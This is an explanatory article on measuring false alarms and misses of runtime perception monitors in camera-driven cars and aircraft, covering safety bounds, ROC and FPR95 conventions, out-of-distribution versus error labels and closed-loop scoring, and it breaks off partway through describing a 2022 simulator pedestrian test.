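# Measuring false alarms and misses of perception monitors in closed-loop operation

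## What does an assumption monitor do, and what are its two kinds of error?

Cars, drones and aircraft increasingly rely on neural networks that turn camera images into estimates, such as where the lane runs or how far away a pedestrian is. These networks learn from examples, and on images unlike those examples their estimates can be badly wrong without any outward sign. A perception monitor is separate software that runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when the estimates no longer seem reliable enough to steer by. The alarm starts a fallback, such as braking to a stop or handing control to a driver. The monitor can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which stops a car that had no need to stop, and a miss, which lets the car drive on with a bad estimate. How often each error happens and how much it matters depend on the whole system, because an alarm changes what the car does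 and therefore the images its camera captures next. Engineers call this closed-loop operation.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Suppose a car drives itself through city streets at up to 50 km/h with one forward camera. (The figures are illustrative.) A laser could measure distances more simply, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simple laser signal cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. An emergency braking system needs that distinction because it should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it a little for a moving vehicle. A car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable.

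Ten times a second the camera delivers a frame. The perception network turns the frame into an estimate of the distance to the nearest pedestrian ahead. A planner uses that distance to decide whether to keep going or brake, and a controller converts the decision into throttle and brake commands. The car moves, and the next frame shows the street from a new position. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a loop as four equations:

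- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control policy: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here sₜ is the true state of the car and street at time t, and eₜ is everything else that shapes the image, such as light and weather. The image is oₜ, the estimated state is ŝₜ, and the command is uₜ. The engineers know π and f, but g and h are black boxes to them. The new state goes back into the sensing equation, so an error in ŝₜ changes the command at time t and, through it, every later image.

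The monitor runs beside h. On each frame it computes a score that should rise as the estimate becomes less trustworthy, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the designers set. The alarm bypasses the planner and triggers the fallback, which in this car brakes hard to a standstill in its lane without using anything from the camera.

### What the safety proof takes for granted

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the car never hits a pedestrian standing in the road. The planner brakes as soon as the estimated distance falls to 25 metres. The brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h, the car travels up to 1.4 metres between the last frame before braking and the next one, 6.9 metres while the brakes engage and 13.8 metres while they slow it to a stop, or up to 22.1 metres in all. If the estimate is never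 more than 2 metres off, the true distance was above 23 metres at that last frame, so the car stops at least 0.9 metres from the pedestrian.

If fog increases the error to 5 metres, the true distance on that last frame may be barely 20 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. The planner and the brakes work as designed, and the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this street.

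The terms used here come from *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). A verification assumption restricts what the engineers cannot know for certain: the state in which the system starts, how it moves, and how its measurements relate to the truth. An assumption is sufficient for a safety property if the engineers can prove the property by assuming it. For the car, the assumptions about the starting distance, the strength of the brakes and the 2-metre error bound are sufficient together. An assumption monitor checks at runtime whether such an assumption still holds, and the monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues build output an estimated probability that it does. When an assumption fails, the safety guarantee no longer applies, and they note that a new proof is very hard to compute while the system is running.

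The error bound on perception is the weakest of the car's assumptions, since nobody can derive from first principles how a street will appear in a camera image. Peper and colleagues describe several closed-loop proofs that assume such bounds. They warn that the bounds can fail after deployment if visual conditions change. Newer proofs have the same weakness. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies the system with a perception surrogate, a model that replaces the real camera, so the result applies to a real vehicle only to the extent that the surrogate resembles its camera. For probabilistic guarantees, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that engineers state their assumptions about the input distribution explicitly and keep them when combining components into a system.

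Designers choose how much error to allow, and that choice directly affects the number of alarms. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) defines a perception fault as an estimation error outside a set the designers have chosen. A large set makes the controller drive cautiously all the time, and a small one makes the system quick to trigger its fallback. If the engineers allowed the car a 10-metre error, the planner would have to brake at 33 metres for every pedestrian, but fewer frames would break the assumption. Ruchkin and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where a proof tolerates no measurement noise, its monitor would reject the model almost constantly on a real system.

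Safety engineers limit their claims to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed the system. For the car this might be city streets in daylight, dry or in light rain. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which the network trained. The ODD and the training data have different boundaries. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) show this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it and may still be OOD for the network.

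Fog and darkness are cases of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, p(x), changes but the distribution of correct labels for a given image, p(y|x), does not. Sinha and colleagues simulated such a shift with an aircraft that taxied along a runway by camera, using a network trained on clear mornings. Rain began 20 seconds into each run. The position estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. However, unusual images are not always dangerous, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that ordinary images can also produce wrong outputs. Researchers therefore disagree over whether a monitor should look for strange inputs or for bad estimates.

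### Where the monitor's errors enter

A monitor cannot repair a broken assumption. It can only bring the car to a state in which the assumption no longer matters. For one episode, meaning one continuous run such as a drive, the probability of harm obeys this bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm occurs while the assumptions hold and no alarm has sounded)
 + P(an assumption fails and no timely alarm sounds)
 + P(an alarm sounds and the fallback leads to harm)

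We call these the design term, the miss term and the fallback term. The bound holds because every drive that ends in harm falls under at least one of them, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent. If no alarm sounded before the harm, either the assumptions still held (the design term) or one had failed (the miss term). If an alarm did sound, either it came too late after a failure, which also counts as a miss, or the fallback had time to act and harm still followed (the fallback term).

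*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same short argument for a gate that checks every action an untrusted controller proposes. The bound sums the risk at each step that the gate certifies an unsafe action, then adds one residual risk for everything settled at design time, including the soundness of the fallback. Keeping the fallback separate from the per-step risks is useful for studying monitors because the fallback can do harm only after an alarm, and the monitor determines how many alarms there are.

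The bound is conservative because its miss term also counts harmless misses, such as an estimate that is 5 metres wrong on an empty street. Only some misses are hazardous, meaning that the system can cause harm after them.

Sinha and colleagues designed a system in which nearly all the risk sits in the miss term. Their controller tolerates any error inside the chosen set, and at every step it keeps ready a fallback plan that ends in a safe region and needs only sensors that still work. What remains is the chance that the monitor stays silent up to and including the first perception fault. They bound that chance, given that a fault occurs, by

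δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the risk the designers accept, n is the number of recorded faults with which they calibrate the monitor, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the situations at the first fault in service differ from the recorded ones. TV is zero if the environment stays the same and the engineers collect their data in the right way. If the environment changes, nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

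Sinha and colleagues observe that earlier work typically assumed a safe fallback was available. Their counterexample is a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision fails, and so may land on a road. The car has the same problem if it brakes hard in front of a lorry or stops on a level crossing.

Aviation has a real example of each error, though the monitors were conventional and no neural networks were involved. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) describes both. The false alarm occurred on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when the monitoring treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a failed data bus. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The automatic reset blanked the pilots' primary instruments while they were trying to recover. The miss occurred in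 February 2005, when an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the display ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think it plausible that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and misses as unsafe, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly counts misses against safety and false alarms against availability. That division works when the fallback term is close to zero. Littlewood and Rushby instead bound the risk per unit time by the rate of undetected failures times the loss from each failure, plus the rate of false alarms times the loss from each false alarm.

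### Counting false alarms and misses

Monitors compute their scores from different data. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, divide monitors that run outside the network into those that check its inputs, its internal activations (the numbers its inner layers compute) and its outputs. Input monitors detect obvious anomalies but are less reliable on subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Activation monitors can reveal more about the cause of an error but often need a lot of computation. Output monitors are simple but work less well in unfamiliar scenes, because neural networks tend to be confidently wrong there.

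Evaluators can count the results in the same way whatever the source of the score. Suppose they collect 10,000 of the car's drives and then determine whether the 2-metre assumption failed in each one. An alarm that came too late counts as no alarm.

| | Assumption failed | Assumption held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely alarm | 90 correct alarms | 210 false alarms | 300 |
| No timely alarm | 10 misses | 9,690 correct silences | 9,700 |
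| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of drives in which the event occurs, here 100 / 10,000 = 1%. The other rates follow from the same counts:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that the monitor caught: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The miss rate is the remainder: 10 / 100 = 10%.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound drives that the monitor interrupted: 210 / 9,900 = 2.1%.
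- Precision is the share of alarms that were correct: 90 / 300 = 30%.

Seven in ten of the monitor's alarms stop the car unnecessarily, even though its false-alarm rate is only 2.1%, because drives without a failure outnumber drives with one by 99 to 1. If failures were ten times rarer and both error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 4%. Accuracy is also a poor measure, because this monitor is right on 97.8% of drives, while one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%.

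The counts also go into the bound on harm. Suppose the design term is 1 in 10,000 and the fallback leads to harm after one alarm in 200. The miss term is 10 / 10,000 = 0.0010 and the fallback term is 300 / 10,000 × 1/200 = 0.00015, so the three terms add up to a probability of harm of at most 0.00125 per drive. Lowering the threshold until only 2 failures go unnoticed raises the number of alarms to 3,000. The miss term falls to 0.0002 but the fallback term grows to 0.0015, so the bound rises to 0.0018 even though the monitor misses fewer failures.

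A better score would reduce both errors, but only up to a point. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines a correct monitor as one that raises an alarm on every unsafe sequence of observations and on no safe one. Even an ideal monitor, as *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) remarks, can misjudge the risk, since it has access to observations and not to the true state. Wan and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for their gate, and its logic carries over to alarms. Take two situations, one that calls for an alarm and one that does not, and let δ now be the total variation distance between the observations they produce. An alarm depends on the observations alone, so its probability can differ between the two situations by at most δ. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is then at most δ, which means

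miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − δ

In thick fog, an empty street and a street with an overlooked pedestrian can look almost identical to the camera. If δ = 0.1, a monitor that misses 5% of those pedestrians must stop the car on at least 85% of the empty streets.

### Ranking cases: ROC, AUROC and FPR95

The table of counts depends on the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. For example, suppose a monitor scores six frames. The assumption fails on three "bad" frames, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and holds on three "good" frames, which score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

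| Alarm when the score is at least | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. The six frames form nine pairs of one bad and one good frame. The bad frames at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three good frames, and the bad frame at 0.3 scores higher than only the good frame at 0.1. The bad frame therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

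AUROC does not depend on any threshold, whereas FPR95, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes, reflects performance at one specific threshold. To compute FPR95, an evaluator sets the threshold so that 95% of the positive class is classified as positive, then reports the share of the negative class that is also classified as positive. With only three frames in each class, 95% has to mean all three. If bad frames are the positive class, the threshold must fall to 0.3 to catch them all. Two of the three good frames then set off the alarm, so FPR95 is a false-alarm rate of 67%. If good frames are the positive class, the threshold must sit above 0.5 to let them all pass. The bad frame at 0.3 then passes too, so for the same monitor and frames, FPR95 is a miss rate of 33%.

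Papers use both conventions. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *OpenOOD* (2022) treat in-distribution images as positive, so their FPR95 counts misses. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 counts false alarms. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) also treats OOD as positive in its ROC curves. Some papers mix the two conventions. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples classified as in-distribution and then links it to "false alarms", although for a monitor those are misses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD images positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images are classified correctly. Taken literally, that would fix the false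 positive rate at 5% for every method, so its FPR95 is presumably the share of OOD images classified as in-distribution. Readers have to check which class each paper calls positive before comparing FPR95 figures.

A monitor that ranks failures well on recorded data also may not achieve its intended error rates in operation. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies, found that one monitor ranked failures effectively but produced 26.5% false alarms with a threshold meant to give 5%.

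## Which events should count as correct alarms?

The table of 10,000 drives counted an alarm as correct if the car's 2-metre error bound had failed. Evaluators could have chosen a different event, and the same alarms would then have had different error rates. Researchers use four:

- Conditions left the ODD.
- The input was unusual compared with the training data (OOD).
- The perception output was wrong.
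- A hazard followed.

These labels can disagree on a single frame. Suppose a car drives into fog, which is outside its ODD. The network was trained on many foggy images, so the frame is not unusual. A pedestrian stands 60 metres ahead and the network estimates 54 metres, an error three times as large as the proof allows. No hazard follows, because the car is still far from its braking point and the estimate is accurate again by the time the car gets there. An alarm on this frame is correct if the monitor is meant to detect ODD exits or wrong estimates, and false if it is meant to detect unusual images or hazards.

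### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many researchers have tested monitors on whether they detect unusual inputs, partly because the test is easy to set up. They take ordinary test images from one dataset, add images from another, and count how often the monitor tells the two apart. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this test measures the wrong thing, since the purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong outputs. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

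D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. An input is out-of-model-scope if the model's answer is not correct when compared with Ω(x), and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly those inputs. For the car, whose network outputs a distance, "correct" would mean within 2 metres of the true distance. The scope is specific to one model, so it changes when the engineers retrain the network, whereas whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data.

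Labels for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and labels for network errors can differ in two ways. The network may handle an unusual input correctly, in which case an OOD alarm stops the car unnecessarily. It may also fail on an ordinary input, such as a pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall on a dry afternoon, where even a perfect OOD detector would not raise an alarm.

"Unusual" also has no sharp boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing marks the step at which the photographs became OOD, and the classifier still got four in five right after the first step.

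To measure how much the two gaps matter, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true OOD labels. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of two network designs with 27 OOD datasets. Some datasets contained new object classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and some contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. In at least half of the scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on ordinary images. New classes should suit an OOD detector best, because a network cannot correctly label an object from a class it was not trained on. Under the other shifts, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

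The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test, which may be far higher than in real operation. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and on every OOD image, and 1% of all images are OOD. A perfect OOD detector would then miss 83% of the network's errors, because those errors occur on ordinary images.

The choice of label also changed which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when the network's internal activations fall outside the ranges recorded during training. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for model errors, but not for OOD images. The label also matters when building monitors. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images as examples of safe inputs, but one of the networks in the study misclassified 127 of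 its own 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

Readers should check what an author means by "out-of-model-scope". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to images for which the network's internal representation lacks the features needed for the task. The paper's detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 at distinguishing image crops that contain a runway from crops that do not. This result does not show how well it detects wrong estimates of a runway that is in view.

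### What OOD detectors measure

Guérin and colleagues object to the goal of OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the two common families of methods fail even at that goal. Feature-based methods measure how far the network's internal features are from those it produced on the training data. Logit-based methods use the logits, the raw class scores from which the network computes its confidence, so they measure how uncertain the classification is among the known labels. Neither quantity is the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

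Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A feature-based method separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Logit-based methods produce both false alarms and misses. When an ordinary photograph shows several objects, the network is less confident in any one label, which makes the photograph hard to distinguish from out-of-distribution (OOD) images (AUROC around 0.6). The network was as confident as usual on pictures of striped textures, even though they were OOD. Across 14 models, logit-based methods accepted on average more than 60% of OOD images when the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary ones.

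OOD detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of a very large model, using the true OOD labels, and its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Measuring disagreement between several plausible models does not solve the problem either, because that disagreement shrinks as the ordinary training data grow, even though the OOD inputs remain just as different from those data.

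Some of these failures may not count as failures if the monitor's job is to catch wrong outputs. A network with low confidence on a crowded photograph is more likely to misclassify it, so an alarm that is false under the OOD label may well be correct under a wrong-output label. The dog that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence is a miss under both labels.

Li and colleagues also question whether a system should flag mild covariate shifts at all. Designers try to build networks whose outputs stay the same when the lighting or an object's position changes, so using those outputs to detect such changes conflicts with that goal. Outlier exposure, a popular way to improve detection, trains the network to give low-confidence outputs on a sample of OOD images. It improved detection on most tests with new classes but reduced the network's accuracy on images with covariate shifts by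 more than 10%. In light fog, a car using this method would have a more reliable alarm but less accurate perception.

Newer monitors are designed to ignore harmless novelty. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a robot monitor that finds anomalies, then uses a vision-language model to separate benign ones from those that threaten the task. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that flags a change in the incoming data only if the change makes the model perform worse. This method evaluates the data as a whole, so it is better suited to deciding when to retrain than when to brake.

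### Input monitoring as a precaution

Stopping on unusual inputs can still be reasonable even if the network might handle them correctly. If the car's engineers tested the 2-metre bound only inside the ODD, they have no evidence that it holds in fog, even if many estimates made in fog turn out to be accurate. The monitor also can't directly check which estimates are accurate.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defend input monitoring on this precautionary ground. They add that strongly abnormal images are relatively rare, so rejecting most of them is acceptable, and that engineers can verify and certify the simple rules in a typical ODD monitor. They put monitors that read the network's features or outputs in a separate category, which they say evaluators should always test against the network's actual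 errors.

Their experiment shows what each approach costs. An aircraft on its landing approach has to find the runway in a camera image, and Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector for this on 6,410 synthetic images. They then added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is inside a permitted approach cone, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolling no more than 10 degrees.
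- The input monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
- The model-based monitor works like Outside-the-Box. It rejects an image if values in the detector's last layer before the output fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

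The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true one was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. The table gives the study's Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost as shares of all images.

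| Monitors | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model-based | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD + input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD + model-based | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Input + model-based | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

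The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them roughly halved the missed errors, from 20.2% to 10.5% of images. However, the combined monitors also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of images, bringing total rejections to 40.8%. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught wrong outputs on 8.2% of images, compared with the 9.7% that the monitors caught. Individually, the ODD and input monitors also did only slightly better than random rejection, while the model-based monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

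The ODD monitor did poorly at finding wrong outputs, but if it is meant to find images taken outside the approach cone, all of its rejections were correct, because it checks the definition of the cone directly.

Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the images. In heavy fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. Their written ODD requires clear daylight without fog, so every alarm in fog is correct under the ODD label, even though their ODD monitor had no weather data. The shares below for the ODD label are calculated from the study's rejection counts.

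| Heavy fog | Input monitor: missed | Input monitor: false alarms | Model-based monitor: missed | Model-based monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event: wrong output | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Event: outside the ODD | 5.3% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

The input monitor rejected almost everything, which is nearly ideal for keeping the system out of fog but excessive for catching errors. The amount a monitor detects also depends on the thickness of the fog.

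The rarity of heavy fog justifies needless rejections in those conditions. If one image in 100 came from heavy fog, the input monitor's needless rejections there would amount to 0.7% of all images. But the same monitor also rejected correct outputs on 15.0% of the images without added fog or other corruption, and rarity does not justify those rejections. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is still too low for safety-critical use.

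### Wrong outputs and hazards

A wrong output may do no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests this with a monitor that learns readable fuzzy rules about the weather, scenes and lighting in which an object detector becomes unreliable. The study scores the monitor on about 2,300 street photographs, using two labels. A misperception is any object the detector missed, and a hazardous misperception is a missed car in the region directly ahead, where the automated vehicle might hit it. The table also includes a simple statistical classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, and all figures are shares of cases.

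| Monitor | Event | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | Any misperception | 1.75% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| Fuzzy | Hazardous misperception | 0% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Naive Bayes | Any misperception | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Naive Bayes | Hazardous misperception | 0.2% | 0.3% | 39.1% |

The fuzzy monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of cases under either label. More than half of those alarms were correct when any missed object counted, but none were when only hazards counted. The study concludes that the monitor can improve safety with little loss of availability. Under the hazard label, however, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have missed the same hazards and caused no false alarms. The evidence for either conclusion is limited, because 0.5% of the photographs is only about 11.

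Comparisons between monitors in this study need care. Caught and missed misperceptions should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector and photographs are the same, but the totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%. The hazard label is also only approximate, because a single missed detection is enough for the label, while a crash with a stopped car takes 14 in a row by the study's calculation.

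*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) shows that small perception errors can be dangerous and large ones harmless. The paper uses a simulated aircraft that taxies by camera. It computes the positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 8 seconds, and labels images taken from them as unsafe. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some positions where the network made large errors, but left it from others where small errors built up. Labels based on error size therefore disagreed with the paper's labels, and changing the error threshold did not remove the disagreement.

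Gupta and colleagues then trained a monitor directly on the hazard labels. It detected between 90% and 97% of the unsafe images from airports and times of day outside its training data. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where two images can look almost the same even though only one leads to the aircraft leaving the runway.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how the choice of event changes the number of correct alarms for a more recent kind of driving model, which states a manoeuvre in words and then outputs a path. The monitor checks the path against the stated manoeuvre, so it tests planning as well as perception. The best version raised 25 alarms on 100 plans. Of these, 21 were correct if the event was a mismatch between the stated manoeuvre and the path, but only 7 were correct if the event was an unsafe path. A better monitor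 would not have removed this difference, because 19 of the 26 mismatches found by human annotators had safe paths. Of the 9 unsafe paths, 2 matched their stated manoeuvre.

For the car, wrong estimates are the natural event to count, because the safety proof depends on the 2-metre bound. Evaluators also need the hazard label to find out which misses are hazardous. But hazards are harder to count once the monitor controls the brakes. If an alarm stops the car in time, no collision follows, and an evaluator who only counts collisions would record the alarm as false. The evaluator has to know what would have happened without the alarm. Gupta and colleagues could work this out because they computed their labels in a simulator with the monitor switched off, but an evaluator on a real street can't repeat the same drive without the alarm.

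## Why can a monitor score well on a dataset and poorly in the loop?

A recording has the opposite limitation because it shows only the drive without the alarm, and nobody can add the alarm's effects afterwards. Many monitor scores come from recordings. The evaluator feeds stored images to the monitor and compares its alarms with the labels, but the alarms don't change how the recorded car drives. In operation, the first alarm starts the fallback, and the images that came next in the recording never occur. A score can therefore be correct for the recording and still poorly predict how often the monitor will stop a car or fail to prevent a crash.

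### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a car runs with one. Suppose two monitors sort drives into a high band and a low band of scores, and order them at random within each band. Monitor A puts 80% of the drives with a failed assumption into its high band, along with 1% of the sound drives. Monitor B puts 99% of the failures there, but also 20% of the sound drives. A random failed drive outscores a random sound one if it alone is in the high band, and half the time if both are in the same band:

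- A: 0.80 × 0.99 + ½ × (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 0.895
- B: 0.99 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.895

The two monitors have the same AUROC and behave very differently once the engineers decide how many false alarms they can tolerate.

| Monitor | AUROC | Failures missed at a 1% false-alarm rate | Failures missed at a 20% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.895 | 20 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
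| B | 0.895 | 95 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

If a car may stop on only 1% of drives without a failure, it needs monitor A, because monitor B would miss almost every failure at that limit. AUROC also stays the same if failures become a hundred times rarer, even though nearly every alarm would then be false. Evaluators can fix both problems by reporting the error rates at the threshold in use, along with a realistic prevalence of failures.

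Timing problems are harder to fix. Suppose the car from the earlier example starts misjudging distance when a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, and the monitor reacts at 15 metres. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car covers the 25 metres in about 18 frames, and the monitor flags the last 11, for a recall of 61%. In the loop, this is a miss, because the car needs 20.7 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h.

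Frame scores also give every error the same weight, although the controller corrects many of them. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a monitor for an aircraft that steers along the runway by camera. The monitor has rules that ignore short dropouts in the network's output, because the steering controller counteracts them. One of its rules raises an alarm only if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. A frame-by-frame evaluation would count each ignored dropout as a miss.

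AUROC contains no information about the fallback either, so it would be the same whether an alarm made the car slow down or stop.

### Scoring what happens after the alarm

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take these consequences into account. They give each state of the world two rewards. The safety reward is low in a dangerous state, for example −1 while the car is colliding with someone. The mission reward measures progress, for example 1 while the car is moving and 0 while it stands still. Adding up the rewards from the next time step to the end of the episode, step T, gives two returns for the input xₜ:

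- Safety return: S(xₜ) = Σ r_S(z_k), for k = t+1 to T
- Mission return: M(xₜ) = Σ r_M(z_k), for k = t+1 to T

Here z_k is the state at step k, and r_S and r_M are the safety and mission rewards. The returns depend on who is in charge. Write f for the perception network alone, (f, m) for the network with monitor m, and f* for perfect perception. Over n test inputs, the three measures are:

- Safety Gain = (1/n) Σ [S with (f, m) − S with f]
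- Residual Hazard = (1/n) Σ [S with f* − S with (f, m)]
- Availability Cost = (1/n) Σ [M with f − M with (f, m)]

Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the hazard of the unmonitored system, which is the same for every monitor. Availability Cost is the progress the system loses because of the monitor. Guerin and colleagues define all three as averages over the whole ODD, weighted by how likely each input is, so the sums above estimate them only if the test inputs are representative.

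Computing the returns requires knowing what happens after each input. A set of separate images does not contain that information, so evaluators usually judge each image alone. They set the safety return to 0 if the output is wrong and no alarm sounds, and to 1 otherwise. They set the mission return to 0 if the output is correct and an alarm sounds, and to 1 otherwise.

| Case | Safety return without → with monitor | Mission return without → with monitor |
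|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, alarm | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Wrong output, no alarm | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Correct output, alarm | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Correct output, no alarm | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Only the first row contributes to Safety Gain, which becomes the number of correct alarms divided by n. Perfect perception always has a safety return of 1, so Residual Hazard becomes the number of misses divided by n, and Availability Cost becomes the number of false alarms divided by n. If each of the 10,000 drives from the first example counts as one input, Safety Gain is 90 / 10,000 = 0.009, Residual Hazard is 10 / 10,000 = 0.001 and Availability Cost is 210 / 10,000 = 0.021. Dividing Safety Gain and Residual Hazard by the share of failures (1%) gives the monitor's recall and miss rate, and dividing Availability Cost by the share of sound drives (99%) gives its false-alarm rate.

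This shortcut assumes that every correct alarm makes the system safe, and that a false alarm never endangers anyone and affects only the image that triggers it. Guerin and colleagues tested what happens to a monitor's score without these assumptions.

### The pedestrian test of 2022

The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes when its object detector finds a pedestrian who overlaps a critical region in front of it. Any alarm from the monitor also stops the car. The monitor raises an alarm if the image contrast falls too low, as in smoke, or if a detection is implausible, such as a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of the car.

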